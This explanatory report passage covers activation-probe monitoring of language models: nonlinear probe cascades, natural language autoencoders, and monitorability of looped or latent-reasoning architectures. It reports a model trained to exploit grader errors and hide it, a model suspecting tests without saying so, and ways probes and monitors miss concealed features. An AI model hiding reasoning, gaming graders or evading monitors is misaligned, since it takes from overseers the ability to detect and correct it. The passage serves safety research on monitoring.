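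Resetting a threshold is easy because harmless prompts are plentiful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 of them should produce about 50 alarms, give or take 7. At 0.1%, they would produce about one, so the developer needs 100,000 prompts to measure the rate to within about a tenth of its value. Unlabelled traffic is good enough for setting the 5% threshold but can mislead at 0.1%, because if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, harmful prompts would cause many of the alarms. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve far from the mean, so the developer should count false alarms at strict thresholds instead of calculating them from an average and a standard deviation.

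### Nonlinear monitors with adjustable cost

If a refitted linear probe does poorly at every depth, the feature may still be present in a nonlinear form. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with higher powers of the activation. Their monitor averages the activations over a prompt to get a vector z and computes

s_n = b + w·z + Σ_{k=2}^{n} Σ_{r=1}^{R} λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r}·z)^k

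where training determines the numbers λ and the vectors u. With n = 1, this is an ordinary linear probe. With n = 2, it can already read the XOR of two bits, because

¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)² = −x₁x₂

which is 1 when the bits differ and −1 when they agree.

A quadratic formula with a separate weight for every pair of coordinates would need about 26 million weights for an activation with 5,120 dimensions. Oldfield and colleagues set R to 64, which reduces this to about 330,000. Their full monitor includes terms up to the fifth power, so it has about 257 times as many weights as the linear probe.

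The linear probe is trained first and frozen, then the quadratic terms are added, trained and frozen, and so on for higher powers. The polynomial therefore still works as a monitor when cut off at any power, so a single probe can run as a cascade. It computes the linear score, converts it to a probability and stops if the answer is clear, for instance below 0.1 or above 0.9. Otherwise it adds the terms of the next power and checks again. On Gemma 3 27B, with suitable cut-offs, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

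Oldfield and colleagues tested the monitor on WildGuardMix, a collection with many prompts designed to evade detection. The table gives F1 as a percentage for whichever of two layers did better on validation data.

| Model | Feed-forward layers | Linear probe | Nonlinear network | Fifth-power monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Dense | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dense | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
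| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |

The nonlinear probe gained at most 1.4 F1 points over the linear probe. The largest and smallest gains both came from mixture-of-experts models, so this architecture does not seem to make nonlinear monitors consistently more useful. Some of these small differences might disappear if each probe had its own threshold, because F1 depends on the threshold. A simpler probe with only quadratic terms scored 84.8 on Llama 3.2 3B, slightly above the full formula.

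Data made a much bigger difference. All four linear probes scored between 95 and 98 on held-out prompts from the training collection, but scored 10 to 12 points lower on the separate test set. A team whose probe does badly on a new model would probably gain more from better training prompts than from adding higher powers to the probe.

For some categories of harmful prompt on some models, however, the gain was larger than the average, with the monitor up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe. Features that depend on a comparison may also benefit more, as they did in Lee and Kondor's test with quadratic probes. The experiments with the monitor mainly concerned harmful prompts and did not test such features. Oldfield and colleagues expect the monitor to need extra safeguards against memorization when there are few examples. It would also have the dilution problem that ruined averaged probes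 on Gemini's longest prompts, because it averages over the whole prompt.

The formula shows exactly how much each pair of coordinates contributes to a score, but this explains little in practice. A request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb scored 18.11, and the most influential pairs added only about 0.005 each.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more flexible and far more expensive fallback, which they developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the monitored one. The first receives a single activation and describes it in up to about 500 tokens of text. The second reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions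 that lead to a close match, measured as

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average of all activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Both models first learn from summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

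The describing model is a full language model, so it may be able to read information that the activation holds in a nonlinear form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The method also needs no labels, so investigators can use it before they know what to look for. But its descriptions may omit a feature that a linear probe could read perfectly, because the training objective barely penalizes leaving out small features. If a feature accounts for 0.1% of the variation between activations, omitting it lowers the score by only about 0.001.

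Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted a transcript if any description mentioned such a suspicion. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion in its text. In ordinary coding sessions they counted two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

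The measurement can also miss suspicion that the model voices. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's text showed more suspicion than the descriptions did. The 50 tokens rarely fell in the short passages where the model voiced suspicion, and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

In another test, AI agents had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained it to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Agents with access to the descriptions could sometimes find the cause without seeing any training data. Noqta, a technology website, puts their success rate at 12–15%, compared with under 3% for other methods, which would still leave most such cases unexplained.

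The layer mattered here too. The outputs of autoencoders trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned the grading system, while the outputs of those trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Even a method that uses a whole language model to read activations can fail if it reads the wrong layer.

A more basic problem is that the descriptions often included made-up details, such as a quotation that was not in the text, and this did not improve with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes or recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these patterns only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up what a model was "thinking".

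This method takes too much compute for routine use on every token. Describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, whereas a linear probe needs one weighted sum per token. A change of architecture also means training both models again. For Gemma 3 27B, most of that training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study it carefully.

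Because these descriptions are costly and can contain false statements, they are better suited to investigating a few important cases than to routine monitoring. For example, after changing models, a team could read descriptions of the activations for harmful prompts that the new probe misses, then train another probe to test any pattern the descriptions suggest.

### Models that reason in activations or reuse layers

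Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which works only if the model writes down the steps that matter. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations because written reasoning may come to reveal less.

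Some architectures could feed activations back into the model in place of written tokens. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report their models' "opaque serial depth", a measure from Google DeepMind. This is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything down. In a 60-layer transformer that writes a token after every pass, the chain is about 60 layers long. If the model instead feeds its final activation back in 1,000 times before writing, the chain can be 60,000 layers long.

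Feeding activations back would affect probes as well as the written reasoning that concerns Redwood Research. A probe could still read the activations at every step, but it would be harder to train because unwritten steps leave no text to label. A developer could give every step the label of the whole episode, but then harmless early steps in a harmful episode would be labeled harmful, much like the harmless openings that Anthropic's weighting is meant to discount.

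Looped models, which run the same layers several times, raise a different problem. If a model runs ten layers four times, each token has four activations at "layer 5", one for each pass. The weights are the same on every pass, which is a reason to expect feature directions to be somewhat stable. Saurez and colleagues' argument implies that a feature should keep the same direction if the same linear map reads it on every pass. But the argument does not cover features the model has not yet computed. For example, a concealed aim might be an XOR-like combination after one pass and become linearly readable after the next.

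The developer of a looped model should fit a probe on each pass and test it on the others. If the number of passes varies with the prompt's difficulty, the test should compare prompts on which the model stops early with prompts on which it runs longer. Otherwise a probe could learn to recognize difficult prompts and appear to detect harmful ones.

### Refit afterwards or require readability in advance

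A monitoring plan needs more than a probe that works on the new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Good monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies. A probe for harmful prompts detects none of these directly, because a model can do all three in response to a harmless request.

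Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on probes, so losing a feature that probes can read will matter more.

One response is that developers can refit their probes when the architecture changes. The evidence supports this quite well for probes that detect harmful requests. Refitted linear probes have worked on dense transformers, mixture-of-experts models, state-space models and hybrids, and the labels can be reused. Refitting a linear probe also takes very little compute compared with training the model. On this view, restricting architectures to protect probes would sacrifice performance unnecessarily, because refitting takes only a few hours of work.

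Refitting a probe to the new model reveals a problem only after the developer has paid to train that model and has a strong incentive to release it. Refitting also depends on realistic test examples, which are hardest to find for deception. In Cooney and colleagues' study, detectors that worked on lies produced by prompting did far worse on lies that came from training. A team could refit a deception probe, see a good score on prompted lies and wrongly conclude that the monitor still works on the new architecture.

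Developers could instead make readability a requirement when choosing the design. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitorability of written reasoning. Redwood Research goes further and wants companies to publish a policy on which architectures could hide reasoning, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how they would trade performance against monitorability. Outside experts would review the evidence regularly, perhaps every six months. The proposal covers large internal prototypes as well as released models, partly because it is easier to abandon a design early in its development.

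These proposals don't set a standard for probes, but a developer could write one. The developer would train small models with the old and new architectures on the same text, fit the same probes to both, and decide beforehand how large a drop in detection at a fixed false positive rate would count against the new design.

Some evidence suggests that design choices can make a network easier to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata describes changes to the image model InceptionV1 that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after the changes, with the same model size and training data. However, this result concerns single neurons, and the original network's final linear classifier already read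 object classes from that layer.

A requirement based on small models could also be wrong for larger ones. Probes for deception did badly on the smallest models in *Telling FIBS*, and one of Jiang's clearest results in small models disappeared at 1.4 billion parameters. Training data and fine-tuning have often affected probes more than architecture has, so a developer could approve a design because probes can read a feature in it, and training could then make that feature unreadable. Choosing among many designs by their scores on a fixed set of probes would favour designs that happen to do well on those probes.

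Testing and refitting probes after training seem sufficient for detecting harmful requests. The case for setting a requirement before training is stronger for designs that replace written reasoning with activations, because refitting a probe can't restore the text that other monitors used. For probes, comparing small models is more useful as an early warning than as a rule for rejecting designs. The developer would still have to repeat the comparison on the finished model, since the error signal that Carmichael measured in Pythia was readable early in training and gone by the end.
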